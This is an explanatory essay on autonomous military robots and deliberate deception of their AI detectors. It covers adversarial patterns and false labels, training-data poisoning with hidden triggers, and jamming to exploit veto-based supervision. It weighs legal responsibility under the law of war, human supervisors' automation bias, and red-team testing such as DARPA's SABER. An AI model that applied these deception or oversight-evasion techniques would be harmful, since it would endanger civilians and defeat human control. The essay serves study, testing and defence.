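### Handbags that look like rifles

An enemy might also want the robot to attack the wrong person. Jonathan Kwik, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, describes two such cases in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024). In one, an enemy makes an autonomous system classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, so that it fires at shoppers instead of the enemy's soldiers. In the other, an enemy hands out bags with an adversarial pattern at a market, and a gun turret guarding a perimeter then shoots defenceless villagers.

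The attacker gains even though no soldier dies. With some printed bags, a weak force could cause enough public outrage to make a rich army withdraw a whole fleet of machines that otherwise work well. The outrage could also turn local people against the army.

Both cases are hypothetical. The 3D-printed turtle shows that someone can cause such an error on purpose, though only under easy conditions, and Kwik acknowledges that causing a particular error is harder than causing any error at all. Such errors can also happen by accident, as when the gun detector in Maryland mistook a snack bag for a weapon.

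Kwik separates the enemy's possible aims because the legal answer depends on them. The enemy may want the robot to shoot civilians or the army that deployed it, or may only want it to waste ammunition, whatever it hits. In the Second World War, Britain fed Germany false intelligence that led German bombers to hit British civilian neighbourhoods. Presumably Britain wanted to protect the real targets, not to destroy homes. An enemy may also want to cause errors of any kind so that the army loses faith in the system, or may just want its own soldiers to go unnoticed.

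### What the law requires when there is doubt

The existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons. Many of its rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Armies must distinguish between civilians and combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives. They may not attack someone who has clearly shown that they intend to surrender or who is too badly wounded to fight, as long as that person commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape.

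The treaty also requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians low, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that they have the wrong target, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

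These duties belong to people, even when software does the identification. An army that knows its detector confuses bags with rifles would struggle to argue that it did everything feasible to check the target if it relied on the detector alone. Lewis's point about patience also applies, because a robot that can safely move closer makes more checking feasible.

The treaty requires armies to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about whether they are one, but it sets no percentage for how much doubt is enough. A 60 per cent chance of a lawful target, as in the earlier example, plainly leaves doubt, but the text doesn't settle whether a 95 per cent chance would too.

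The rule means that the threshold for raising an alarm cannot also be the threshold for firing. When a robot raises an alarm at a 5 per cent chance of danger, the object or person is probably harmless. A threshold that low is sensible if the alarm only makes someone take another look, but opening fire at the same threshold would reverse the presumption.

The United States has not ratified the treaty, and until 2023 the Pentagon denied in its Law of War Manual that any such legal presumption existed. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) reports that leading experts called this a "clear error". The Pentagon had argued in the old manual that fighters would exploit a presumption by mixing with civilians, endangering more civilians. Since July 2023, commanders have had to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are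 military objectives, according to the wording quoted in another Lieber Institute article.

The "available information" can include a detector's mistakes. If the screen labels a handbag "rifle", that label is information indicating a military objective. The U.S. Department of Defense says that commanders may still act quickly on good-faith assessments of what they know at the time. A commander who fired at a shopper because of a false label might therefore have followed the manual. Much would depend on whether the army had found out how often the detector made that mistake and had told the commander.

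### Why fooling a robot is usually legal

Fooling the enemy is generally lawful. The Protocol permits ruses of war and gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Zebra stripes on a military truck fit easily among these, as does a pattern that stops a robot from detecting a soldier.

The Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone, with the intention of betraying that trust. Examples are pretending to surrender and pretending to be a civilian. The ban is partly meant to protect people who really are surrendering, because soldiers who have been tricked in this way may stop accepting surrenders.

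Suppose a soldier wears a patch that makes a robot label him "civilian", walks past it and then attacks. Whether this is perfidy depends on whether a machine can count as the deceived party. One view is that the robot acts on behalf of its army, so fooling the robot amounts to fooling the army. Kwik prefers the view that the rule refers to a human enemy, since a machine only carries out its programming. He thinks the argument for perfidy is stronger if an operator calls off a shot because the screen says "civilian".

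On Kwik's reading, which he offers only as a preliminary thought, the same patch could be perfidy against a supervised robot and a lawful ruse against an autonomous one. This is awkward because an army whose robots had been fooled by the patch would have good reason to make them give less weight to the label "civilian", which would put real civilians at risk.

He also doubts that making a robot detect dozens of imaginary civilians on a roof, so that it calls off an attack, would count as human shielding. The ban on human shields exists to keep real civilians out of danger, and there are none on the roof.

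A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons, also bans some disguised explosives. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), describes a ban on booby-traps in the form of "apparently harmless portable objects", such as children's toys, that are specifically designed to contain explosives. A bomb built to look like a soccer ball would probably break this rule.

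A bomb with "soccer ball" written on it is a less clear case. To a child it still looks like a bomb, or at least a strange metal object with writing on it, and only the robot's software classifies it as a ball. The rule is meant to protect people who might pick up things that look safe. The label probably doesn't break this ban unless lawyers extend "apparently harmless" to cover how a machine classifies an object. The person who plants the bomb still has to obey the other rules, including the ban on attacking civilians.

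### When the deceiver becomes the attacker

If a robot shoots shoppers because of a pattern on their bags, both sides can deny that the attack was theirs. The army can say that the enemy caused it, and the enemy can say that it only handed out bags. This also matters before the shooting, because the attacker has the duty to weigh civilian harm. Kwik warns that neither side will do so if neither thinks it is the attacker.

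The traditional answer is that the robot's army is the attacker, just as a bomb that misses because the enemy misdirected it is still an attack by the side that dropped it. The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence, and placing a bag is not violent. But since cyberattacks became common, many lawyers have judged acts that are harmless in themselves by whether their consequences are violent.

The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 guide to the law of armed conflict, takes a middle position. People who interfere with an enemy weapon become responsible as attackers if they direct it at targets they choose, or if they intend it to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately. If they only foresee that it will fire indiscriminately, they may breach a general duty of care towards civilians, but the main duties seem to stay with the weapon's owner. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, likewise distinguishes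 taking over a weapon from a "parry", which only diverts the attack from its intended target.

Kwik goes further and argues that foreseeing the harm should be enough to make the deceiver responsible. He reasons that even a careful army often can't detect this kind of deception before the weapon goes wrong, so the deceiver may be the only one able to protect the people nearby. A deceiver who can foresee violent results would have to check what the robot is likely to hit, weigh the civilian harm, and use the deception when few civilians are around.

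Under this test, someone who gives out the bags so that the turret will shoot villagers is attacking civilians and may be guilty of a war crime. Someone who only wants the robot to waste ammunition, but tricks it next to a crowded market, also takes on an attacker's duties. Someone who secretly corrupts a model's training data a month before the army decides where to use it does not take on these duties, because the harm is too remote to foresee in any detail. But they do if they have hidden a trigger in the model and can choose when to set it off.

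The "soccer ball" label, by contrast, makes the robot less likely to use force, so while the bomb underneath is itself an attack, the label alone is hard to call one. Some lawyers would still count the label as an attack if it seriously damaged an enemy's military capability.

In every case, the army must monitor its robots, make them harder to fool and step in when they endanger civilians. Even if the enemy breaks the law, the army must still obey it. However, Kwik holds the army responsible only for deceptions it could have foreseen and identified. Researchers have been publishing work on misleading labels and patterns for years, so an army could hardly call this whole category of deception unforeseeable, even if it had never seen a particular pattern.

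Proof is harder because the test depends on what the deceiver knew or wanted, and Boothby himself concedes that intent is difficult to establish. Kwik suggests inferring intent from the technique, since a hidden trigger that works at a chosen moment leaves little doubt about the deceiver's purpose. But he also expects that the army using the robot will often be the only party able to analyse what went wrong, and that army has an interest in finding the enemy responsible.

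The deceiver may also know too little to foresee what the deception will do. From across a market, a turret that fires by itself can look the same as one with a human gunner, and a pattern that fools the machine might not fool the gunner. Kwik's argument for shifting responsibility to the deceiver is strongest when people can't see the deception. If soldiers could have noticed that half the people in the market were carrying the same strange bag, their army has a weaker claim that it couldn't have prevented the attack.

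Kwik accepts that much of the evidence will be missing or secret, and says he is writing mainly for people on both sides who want to obey the law. His test would do little to restrain a group that wants civilians to die.

### The Geneva decision

None of these rules was written for robots that can be fooled, and countries have spent more than a decade discussing whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. On 21 November 2026, a CCW conference in Geneva agreed to start developing such rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to draft an international agreement and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

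The wording was a compromise. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The CCW has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block the result. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate".

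The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and limits on the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons could cover a robot that an enemy can fool with a printed pattern, depending on how the experts define "unpredictable".

The definition of an autonomous weapon will matter just as much. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes such weapons as selecting and engaging targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. The operator who approved the launch against the F/A-18 in 2003 provided human input, but added no scrutiny of his own. Under a definition like this one, a patrol robot whose operator approves every shot would probably fall outside the new rules, even if the operator relied on a false name each time.

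## What a human supervisor can and cannot catch

Almost anyone who saw a bomb with "soccer ball" written on it would not be fooled. A human supervisor is therefore a strong defence against a false label, but only if the army organises supervision so that the supervisor sees the bomb.

### Who looks at the picture

The operator may watch all of the robot's video, with the software's labels and boxes drawn on top. Or the operator may do other work until the software raises an alarm, then look only at the image that triggered it, which is how airports screen checked luggage. An army can also give the operator a veto. The robot then announces its next action and proceeds unless someone stops it within a time limit, such as ten seconds.

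| Arrangement | False alarm | Missed threat |
|---|---|---|
| Operator watches all video | Operator can catch it | Operator can catch it |
| Operator sees only alarms | Operator can catch it | Nobody looks |
| Operator can veto an action | Operator can catch it, if there is time | Nobody looks |

An operator who sees only alarms can dismiss a false one, as the school security staff in Baltimore County did with the snack bag. But if a false label on a bomb fools the robot, the robot raises no alarm and the operator never sees the bomb. A veto doesn't help either, because a robot that has classified the bomb as a ball drives on without announcing an attack or emergency stop that the operator could veto.

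Suppose the software detects 40 per cent of disguised bombs, as in the earlier invented example, and the operator confirms 95 per cent of the real alarms. If the operator sees only the alarms, the software and operator together catch 38 per cent of the bombs (0.4 × 0.95), and even a perfect operator could catch no more than 40 per cent. If the operator also watches all the video and spots 60 per cent of the bombs the software missed, the total rises by 36 percentage points (0.6 × 0.6), to 74 per cent.

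Armies will still be tempted to have supervisors check only the alarms because it saves so much time. The patrol in that example passed 2,000 objects a day and raised about 20 alarms. At five seconds each, checking every object would take almost three hours, and checking the alarms would take less than two minutes.

### When the software's marks make people search less

The 60 per cent in that calculation may be too high, because people search differently once software has marked the picture. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked paid online workers to look for a perfect T among similar shapes on a cloudy grey background. Without help, the workers found about 74 per cent of the Ts. Other groups did the same task with blue boxes around some shapes, supposedly drawn by a machine-learning model. The researchers placed the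 boxes themselves, so they controlled how often the "model" was wrong.

When the model missed a T, people found it less often than workers who had no help. False alarms were much easier to catch, since people only had to check the shape inside the box. But people got worse at even this check when the model was right 95 per cent of the time, apparently because they had stopped expecting errors.

People who knew how accurate their model was did better. In the group whose model was right only half the time, those who estimated its accuracy correctly answered correctly in 85 per cent of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 67 per cent for those who overestimated it. Telling operators how often the software misses things might help, though careful searchers may simply have been better at noticing the errors.

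A T among Ls is a poor stand-in for a roadside bomb. The bomb may be much easier to recognise, but it is also much rarer. The Ts appeared in 60 per cent of the images, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

The experiment most like a search for bombs used sonar images of the seabed, of the kind that uncrewed vehicles collect. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 active-duty US military personnel who had trained for this work. The operators searched long images for a few threatening objects. In some sessions, software circled suspicious places, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle.

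The operators found 79.4 per cent of the main targets with the software's circles and 78.7 per cent without them, so the software made no measurable difference. They accepted 26.8 per cent of the wrong circles and rejected 21.7 per cent of the right ones, although they could zoom in on the raw image and take their time. The software's own detection rate is secret, so readers cannot tell how many of its misses the operators caught.

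After about 24 hours awake, the operators still found 78.3 per cent of the targets, but their confidence had become a worse guide to whether they were right. The navy uses such confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate. The operators had the software's circles in every session when they were tired, so the study can't show whether the software protected them from the effects of tiredness. They would also have less time on a live patrol, and the targets in the study weren't disguised.

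### Changing a correct answer

Most military experiments on automation bias test whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they fail to notice something when no alarm sounds. The most worrying results come from a simulated drone mission that Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*.

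Each participant saw eight images, one after another, for 0.65 seconds each. Every image had a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave an opinion, which was random, though the participants didn't know this. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

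When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Many of the answers they abandoned were correct, and accuracy across all the disagreements fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. Someone in the online group who always deferred to the robot would have scored about 35 per cent. Participants had been reminded that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong.

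The symbol had disappeared, so participants could only weigh their own memory against the robot's answer. The online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so deferring to it wasn't obviously foolish. An operator with a bomb still on the screen can look again, so the results may apply better to one who glimpsed an object once before the picture froze. Holbrook and colleagues accept that their task is nothing like real military procedures and want to see it repeated with soldiers.

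In Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), about 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, and at least in the easier rounds they could check the picture for themselves. They then got advice, which could be right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst.

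People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the cases with advice. They did so more often in harder rounds and when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Not all of these changes were mistakes, since the advice was sometimes right.

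In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had some university education. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences.

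The cadets' training may explain this, but the study can't prove it. In practice, the cadets got 77 per cent right and the public group got 52 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, so the public group had more reason to take advice. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested. That is sensible if the tests resemble the mission and include disguised objects.

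Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The number of trials nearly equals the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the trials seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet and there was nothing to change.

A human supervisor can also cause deaths by rejecting a system's correct advice. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew overruled it.

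Other research suggests that experts are better at resisting bad advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found clear bias used online workers with little reason to care. But the sonar operators were also experts, and they accepted about a quarter of the wrong circles.

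### What makes the check work better

The operator needs to see the raw image next to the machine's label, because they can't check the label without it. Even an image may not be enough, as in the Florida clarinet case, so operators may also need a longer clip or a way to call someone nearby.

Asking for the human judgement first should also help, since people can't copy an answer they haven't seen. But all three experiments with advice had people judge first, so they don't show how much difference this makes. People in the drone task still gave way to the AI most of the time. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set period before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced over-reliance, but the task was planning healthy meals.

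On a patrol, the operator would have to judge every object before seeing the robot's label, which would again require the three hours of checking. Doing this only for alarms would be more practical, but it wouldn't help with bombs the robot missed.

Too many false alarms can make people ignore real ones. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* tested airport screeners with a detector that raised a false alarm for 20 per cent of harmless bags. About 30 per cent of its alarms were real, yet the screeners ignored around half of the real alarms for difficult targets. In the earlier patrol example, less than 1 per cent of alarms were real. If the patrol's operator also ignored half of the real alarms, the alarms-only arrangement would catch 20 per cent of disguised bombs instead of 38 per cent.

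One safeguard is to prevent supervisors from dismissing alarms based only on a screen image. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, screeners and the machine together detected explosives better when screeners could not clear the machine's alarms, though false alarms rose slightly. An unarmed patrol robot could follow the same rule by stopping for a closer look after every alarm, but an alarm alone can't justify an armed robot opening fire.

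Airports also keep screeners alert for rare threats by inserting stored pictures of weapons and bombs into the X-ray images and telling screeners how they did, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening* describes. An army could insert pictures of labelled bombs into the patrol video in the same way. This would give operators practice with disguises and show the army how many bombs they miss, but only if the operators are watching all of the video.

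Adding a second operator may help less than expected. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* describes research in which some flight crews had automated cues that were sometimes wrong, while others had a paper checklist. The crews with automated cues made the wrong decision more often and talked to each other less before deciding.

Choosing the right operators might help more. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people compared faces with help from a system that was right 95 per cent of the time. On average they did no better than the system alone, but about 9 per cent got every answer right. Those who matched or beat the system had tended to score higher without help.

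### Several robots and a bad radio link

A Ukrainian commander wants one "dispatcher" to run several ground robots, which would spread one person's attention over several screens. Suppose a roadside object stays in clear view for ten seconds, and the operator looks at each screen in turn for five. The operator would get a full five-second look at the object half of the time with two robots, and a quarter of the time with four. An alarm would draw the operator to the right screen, but the robot won't raise one for a bomb it has labelled harmless.

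Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many patrol robots one person can safely watch. Self-driving cars offer some guidance. Cummings writes that every company running them depends on remote operators, who interpret the scene for the car or take over the driving. Remote operators help most when something has visibly gone wrong, such as when a car is stuck. When a robot misidentifies a bomb with high confidence, the supervisor sees no such sign, because the robot appears to be working normally.

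Radio delays also shorten the time for a veto. If the limit is ten seconds, and the picture and the operator's answer each take three seconds to transmit, the operator has four seconds to decide. People in the aircraft experiments had at least seven seconds and nothing else to do. The picture is also three seconds old when it arrives, so the person in it may have since dropped the rifle.

If the link fails completely, a robot that needs an operator's approval can't fire, but one that fires unless the operator vetoes it will go ahead, because it can't distinguish an operator who agrees from one who never got the message. An enemy could exploit this by jamming the radio just after showing the robot a false target.

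Armies want autonomy partly because radio links fail. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that autonomy is most useful in conditions such as lost communications, where AI's fragility is also most dangerous and no human is there to step in.

### Approving each attack or certifying the weapon

Cummings argues that weapons move too fast for people to supervise them live in any meaningful way, so safety should depend instead on "meaningful human certification" beforehand. This would depend on the physical testing she recommends, but test ranges are expensive, and she says the US government has significantly cut the staff who test and evaluate AI.

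Amoroso and colleagues want a person to remain the fail-safe. They argue that a small change to an image can make software mistake a school bus for an ostrich, an error no human operator would make. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Amoroso and colleagues take this to mean that a person must always decide whether to attack a human being, and that software may only advise. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would limit the targets, area and duration of use, and require supervision by people who can step in and switch the weapon off in time.

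The two sides disagree less about very fast weapons than they seem to. Amoroso and colleagues note that defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which attack only objects, are not considered problematic, because they protect people by reacting faster than a human could. Cummings's argument from speed is strong for such weapons. But a patrol robot with no crew on board can usually wait for a supervisor's answer, so speed is a weak reason to let it fire at a person without approval.

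Deception is also a problem for certification, because certifying a robot against known disguises offers little protection against new ones. Amoroso and colleagues point out that a system people understand and can predict may suddenly become unpredictable when someone attacks it.

Live approval is a safeguard only if the operator checks the system's judgment, and the evidence that operators do so is mixed. The Patriot operator who approved the launch at an American jet in 2003 did not scrutinize the decision himself. Altered images can also mislead the operator. Amoroso and colleagues describe an altered picture of a truck that software still classified correctly, although its explanation for the classification highlighted only the cloudy sky. An operator who relied on such explanations could reject a correct answer or, with a different alteration, accept a wrong one.

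Outsiders also have difficulty verifying that a person really decided to attack. Amoroso and colleagues support a proposal for weapons that automatically record how operators took part in each attack, so that an international body could request the records if it suspected a violation. The records would be more useful if they included what the operator saw and for how long, because a log showing only that someone pressed "approve" would have made the 2003 launch look properly supervised.

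There is a good case for requiring both human approval before each shot and certification before an armed patrol robot goes into service. Certification can also measure how often the robot misses bombs, because testers can put disguised bombs along a road and count how many it drives past. Approval doesn't catch these misses, since a robot that mistakes a bomb for a ball drives past it without sending the operator an approval request.

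## Field testing against deliberate deception

To find out how often a robot drives past disguised bombs, an army has to put disguised dummy bombs along a road and count the ones the robot misses. Testing the detector on stored photographs is much cheaper, but its scores can drop sharply outdoors even when nobody is trying to deceive the robot.

### Why laboratory scores don't carry over

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Simpson's estimate that, on data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, although it was 90 per cent confident in its answers.

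The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test doesn't show which change caused the failure. The confidence score is more worrying, because an operator who saw "90 per cent" had no hint that anything was wrong. Simpson blamed unsuitable training data. Armies often have many images from one viewpoint, such as a satellite's, and few from any other. This is a problem for a robot whose camera sits close to the ground.

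A Finnish project tested detectors on a ground robot, the Laykka, which is cheap enough to sacrifice. For *Image partitioning with windowed and panoramic configuration for passive 360-degree camera*, Borzyszkowski, Andersson and colleagues (2025) collected 7,323 photographs of two armoured vehicles, the BMP-2 and the CV90. They trained three detectors to find the vehicles and tell them apart, then compared the detectors on photographs not used in training.

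| Detector | Detection accuracy (0 to 100) | BMP-2 named correctly | CV90 named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet D1 | 56.7 | 99% | 90% |
| SSD ResNet50 | 51.1 | 87% | 64% |
| Faster R-CNN ResNet50 | 50.1 | 88% | 72% |

For the live demonstration in a snowy forest, the team chose Faster R-CNN, although it had the lowest detection accuracy of the three detectors. In early trials, some of the detectors ran too slowly on the robot's small computer or kept losing the vehicle in the winter landscape. Faster R-CNN tracked the vehicle more steadily, even when it was partly hidden. Using this detector, the robot stayed where it was when a CV90 drove past and began to follow the BMP-2, as intended.

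The researchers did not try every detector in the demonstration and recorded no figures for comparing them, so the change in ranking rests on their judgement. The change is still plausible because a score on photographs doesn't measure how fast a detector runs on the robot's own computer or how steady its results are from one frame to the next.

Faster R-CNN, the winner of the demonstration, mistook the CV90 for the BMP-2 on photographs 28 per cent of the time. A few good runs in one forest can't show that this problem had gone away. Five runs without a mistake, for example, would be compatible with an error rate as high as 45 per cent.

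### How many trials a claim needs

That 45 per cent comes from a short calculation. If a robot misses a share p of all threats, and the trials are independent of each other, the chance that it gets through n trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want 95 per cent confidence, so they rule out any miss rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of

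(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after 300 trials without a miss, the true miss rate could still be about 1 per cent.

The last column of the table is for an army that wants to make the same claim about each of the 40 combinations of ten disguises and four lighting conditions.

| Claim about the miss rate | Clean trials needed | For 40 combinations |
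|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 1,160 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 2,360 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 11,960 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 119,800 |

If each trial takes ten minutes, the 11,960 trials for the 1 per cent claim take about 2,000 hours, which is a working year for one robot or five weeks for ten. Testers can't save time by counting each video frame as a trial, since successive frames aren't independent.

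A very good robot that misses only 0.1 per cent of threats would still be expected to miss about 12 times in 11,960 trials, so an army that accepted no misses would reject it. Testers can allow for occasional misses by running more trials. To support the 1 per cent claim for one combination, they need 473 trials if the robot misses once and 628 if it misses twice.

Finding a serious weakness takes far less work than proving a robot is safe. If a disguise fools the robot 60 per cent of the time, as in the earlier invented example, five trials have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one miss.

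These numbers apply only to the disguises that the testers tried. They can be extended to the field only if the disguises there resemble the tested ones, and the enemy chooses what to use. Thousands of trials without a failure on labels and printed patterns would not show whether the system can detect a person under a cardboard box, a disguise used in DARPA's trial with the Marines. Testing an eleventh disguise takes about 1,200 more trials, while the enemy may be able to invent one in an afternoon. An army therefore also needs a red team, a group of testers who play the enemy and look for ways to make the system fail.

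### DARPA's SABER programme

In March 2025, DARPA announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme to build such a team. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly shown attacks on AI in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. The results may not carry over to a battlefield, where attacks could be weaker or stronger than the published ones. DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, describes the security risks of AI systems in military use as "largely unknown".

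In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), SABER's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, describes the design to possible bidders. The red team consists of contractors, who develop the attacks and combine them into a toolkit, and a government team, which uses the toolkit in field exercises. Blue teams bring the existing autonomous vehicles and drones that the red team attacks.

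The red team can combine four kinds of attack: physical objects such as patterns and decoys, manipulation of the AI's data or model, cyber attacks, and electronic warfare such as jamming. Jamming might cut a drone off from its operator while false sensor data misleads the software that takes over. Jamming the radio alone doesn't count, because the attack has to affect the AI.

Bastian's slides mark eight places where an enemy could interfere, from the scenes where an army collects training images to the finished model's view of the battlefield. He told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work had focused too much on the model and too little on everything around it. In a patrol robot, the parts around the model include the stored map.

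The 24-month programme begins with four months of preparation, followed by nine months of exercises with a self-driving ground vehicle, nine months with a drone, and a short final stage for writing up the lessons. Each nine-month block has experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that each experiment lasts about a week and that the red team's knowledge of the target will vary, from full access to almost none. The red team must also deal with several sensors at once, and its score depends partly on the decisions of a person supervising the system.

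DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with the formula

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to 1. For the ground vehicle, performance means average speed. DARPA wants R to exceed its starting value by 10 per cent in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth.

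Suppose the weights are equal and an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 10 km/h, so P is 0.5. If T is 0.6 and C is 0.4, R is 2. An attack that slowed the vehicle to 5 km/h for the same time and money would raise R to 2.4 and meet the 20 per cent target. But the red team could also reach 2.4 with the original attack by cutting T from 0.6 to 0.35. A rising R therefore shows that the red team is improving, which is what DARPA wants to know, but it doesn't measure how safe the vehicle is.

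Measuring an attack by how much it slows the vehicle creates a larger gap. If a vehicle drives past a mislabelled bomb without slowing down, the attack counts as a failure. SABER's ground exercise is good at finding tricks that stop or delay a robot, but its main score would miss the soccer-ball trick.

Written labels may not feature much in the programme. DARPA told bidders that it covers small models that classify what they sense, and that large general-purpose models and language-driven systems are out of scope. That probably excludes most vision-language models, which can read labels. DARPA also excluded the development of defences, although the red team will tell the blue teams what it finds.

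SABER had published no results as of early December 2026. DARPA expected to start the program in November 2025, so the last ground experiment would have been due around the end of November 2026, but the work may have begun later. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced only in May 2026 that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract to develop the physical attacks and take part in field tests. Much of the work is classified and DARPA must approve any publication, so outsiders may never see the success rates.

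### A test plan for a patrol robot

Bastian said in his 2025 presentation that the Pentagon had no test ground for AI red teams and no proper guidelines for certifying them. The experiments described so far still suggest what a test of a patrol robot should include. The numbers in the plan below are suggestions.

The testers lay out inert dummy bombs along a road that the developers have never seen. Each type of dummy appears bare, with a false written label, with a blank sheet of the same size, with a computed pattern, and partly covered. As in the earlier A4 test, the blank sheet shows whether the robot was fooled by what was on the paper or failed because the paper hid too much of the bomb.

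The road also needs many harmless lookalikes, such as real balls, boxes and scrap metal, some with the same labels and patterns. Otherwise a robot that stopped for everything would get a perfect score. For an armed robot, the testers replace the weapon with a recorder and add people carrying tools or musical instruments, as well as actors who surrender. They count every request to fire at these people as an error, even if the operator refuses it.

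Testers should use terrain and weather that differ from those in the training images, and report results on new terrain separately. In their mine-detection study, Lekhak and colleagues found a drop in performance that an average over Italy and the United States would have hidden.

A trial counts as a success only if the soldiers behind the robot get a warning in time. A robot that labels a bomb "ball" passes if it still raises an alarm because the object wasn't there yesterday, while a robot that correctly labels it "bomb" fails if it can't reach its operator. The testers also log the image, the detector's output, the map entry, the alarm and the operator's response separately, because a bomb that scored just below the alarm threshold needs a different fix from one that the operator saw and dismissed.

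Operators should work as they would on a real patrol, with the usual number of robots, the usual radio delays and a full shift. Threats should also be as rare as they are on a real road. But testing requires thousands of trials, and a realistic patrol might meet only one bomb in several days. The army could measure the robot's own misses on a course with many planted threats, and use fewer, longer patrols to measure how well the operators perform.

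The red team then has a fixed period, say two weeks, to try any deception it likes. It starts with only what an enemy could learn by watching the robot from a distance, and later receives a complete robot, as if it had captured one. The testers record which tricks worked and how long each took to find. A trick that an outsider finds in an hour is more urgent than one that takes experts ten days with a copy of the model, but both belong in the next round of counted trials.

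The army should set the error limits for release before testing begins, and apply them to the worst disguise instead of the average, because an enemy will use whichever one works. The limits should also depend on how soldiers will use the robot's results. If they will treat the road as unchecked whatever the robot finds, even a mediocre detector may be worth having. If they will drive down it because the robot marked it as clear, a miss rate below 1 per cent for every disguise would be a reasonable minimum. None of the mine detectors in Lekhak and colleagues' study would come close, even though the mines were undisguised and therefore easier to find.

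Each update to the model requires a new test, because retraining a detector to recognise one disguise can make it worse at recognising another. Repeating all 12,000 trials would take ten robots five weeks, by which time the developers might have another update ready. Testers can save time by running the old and new models on the sensor recordings from all earlier trials, which takes hours, and then repeating the outdoor trials for the disguises that came closest to working. They should keep some disguises secret from the developers and replace them regularly, because once pictures of a disguise enter the training data, detecting it shows only that the model has learned that example.

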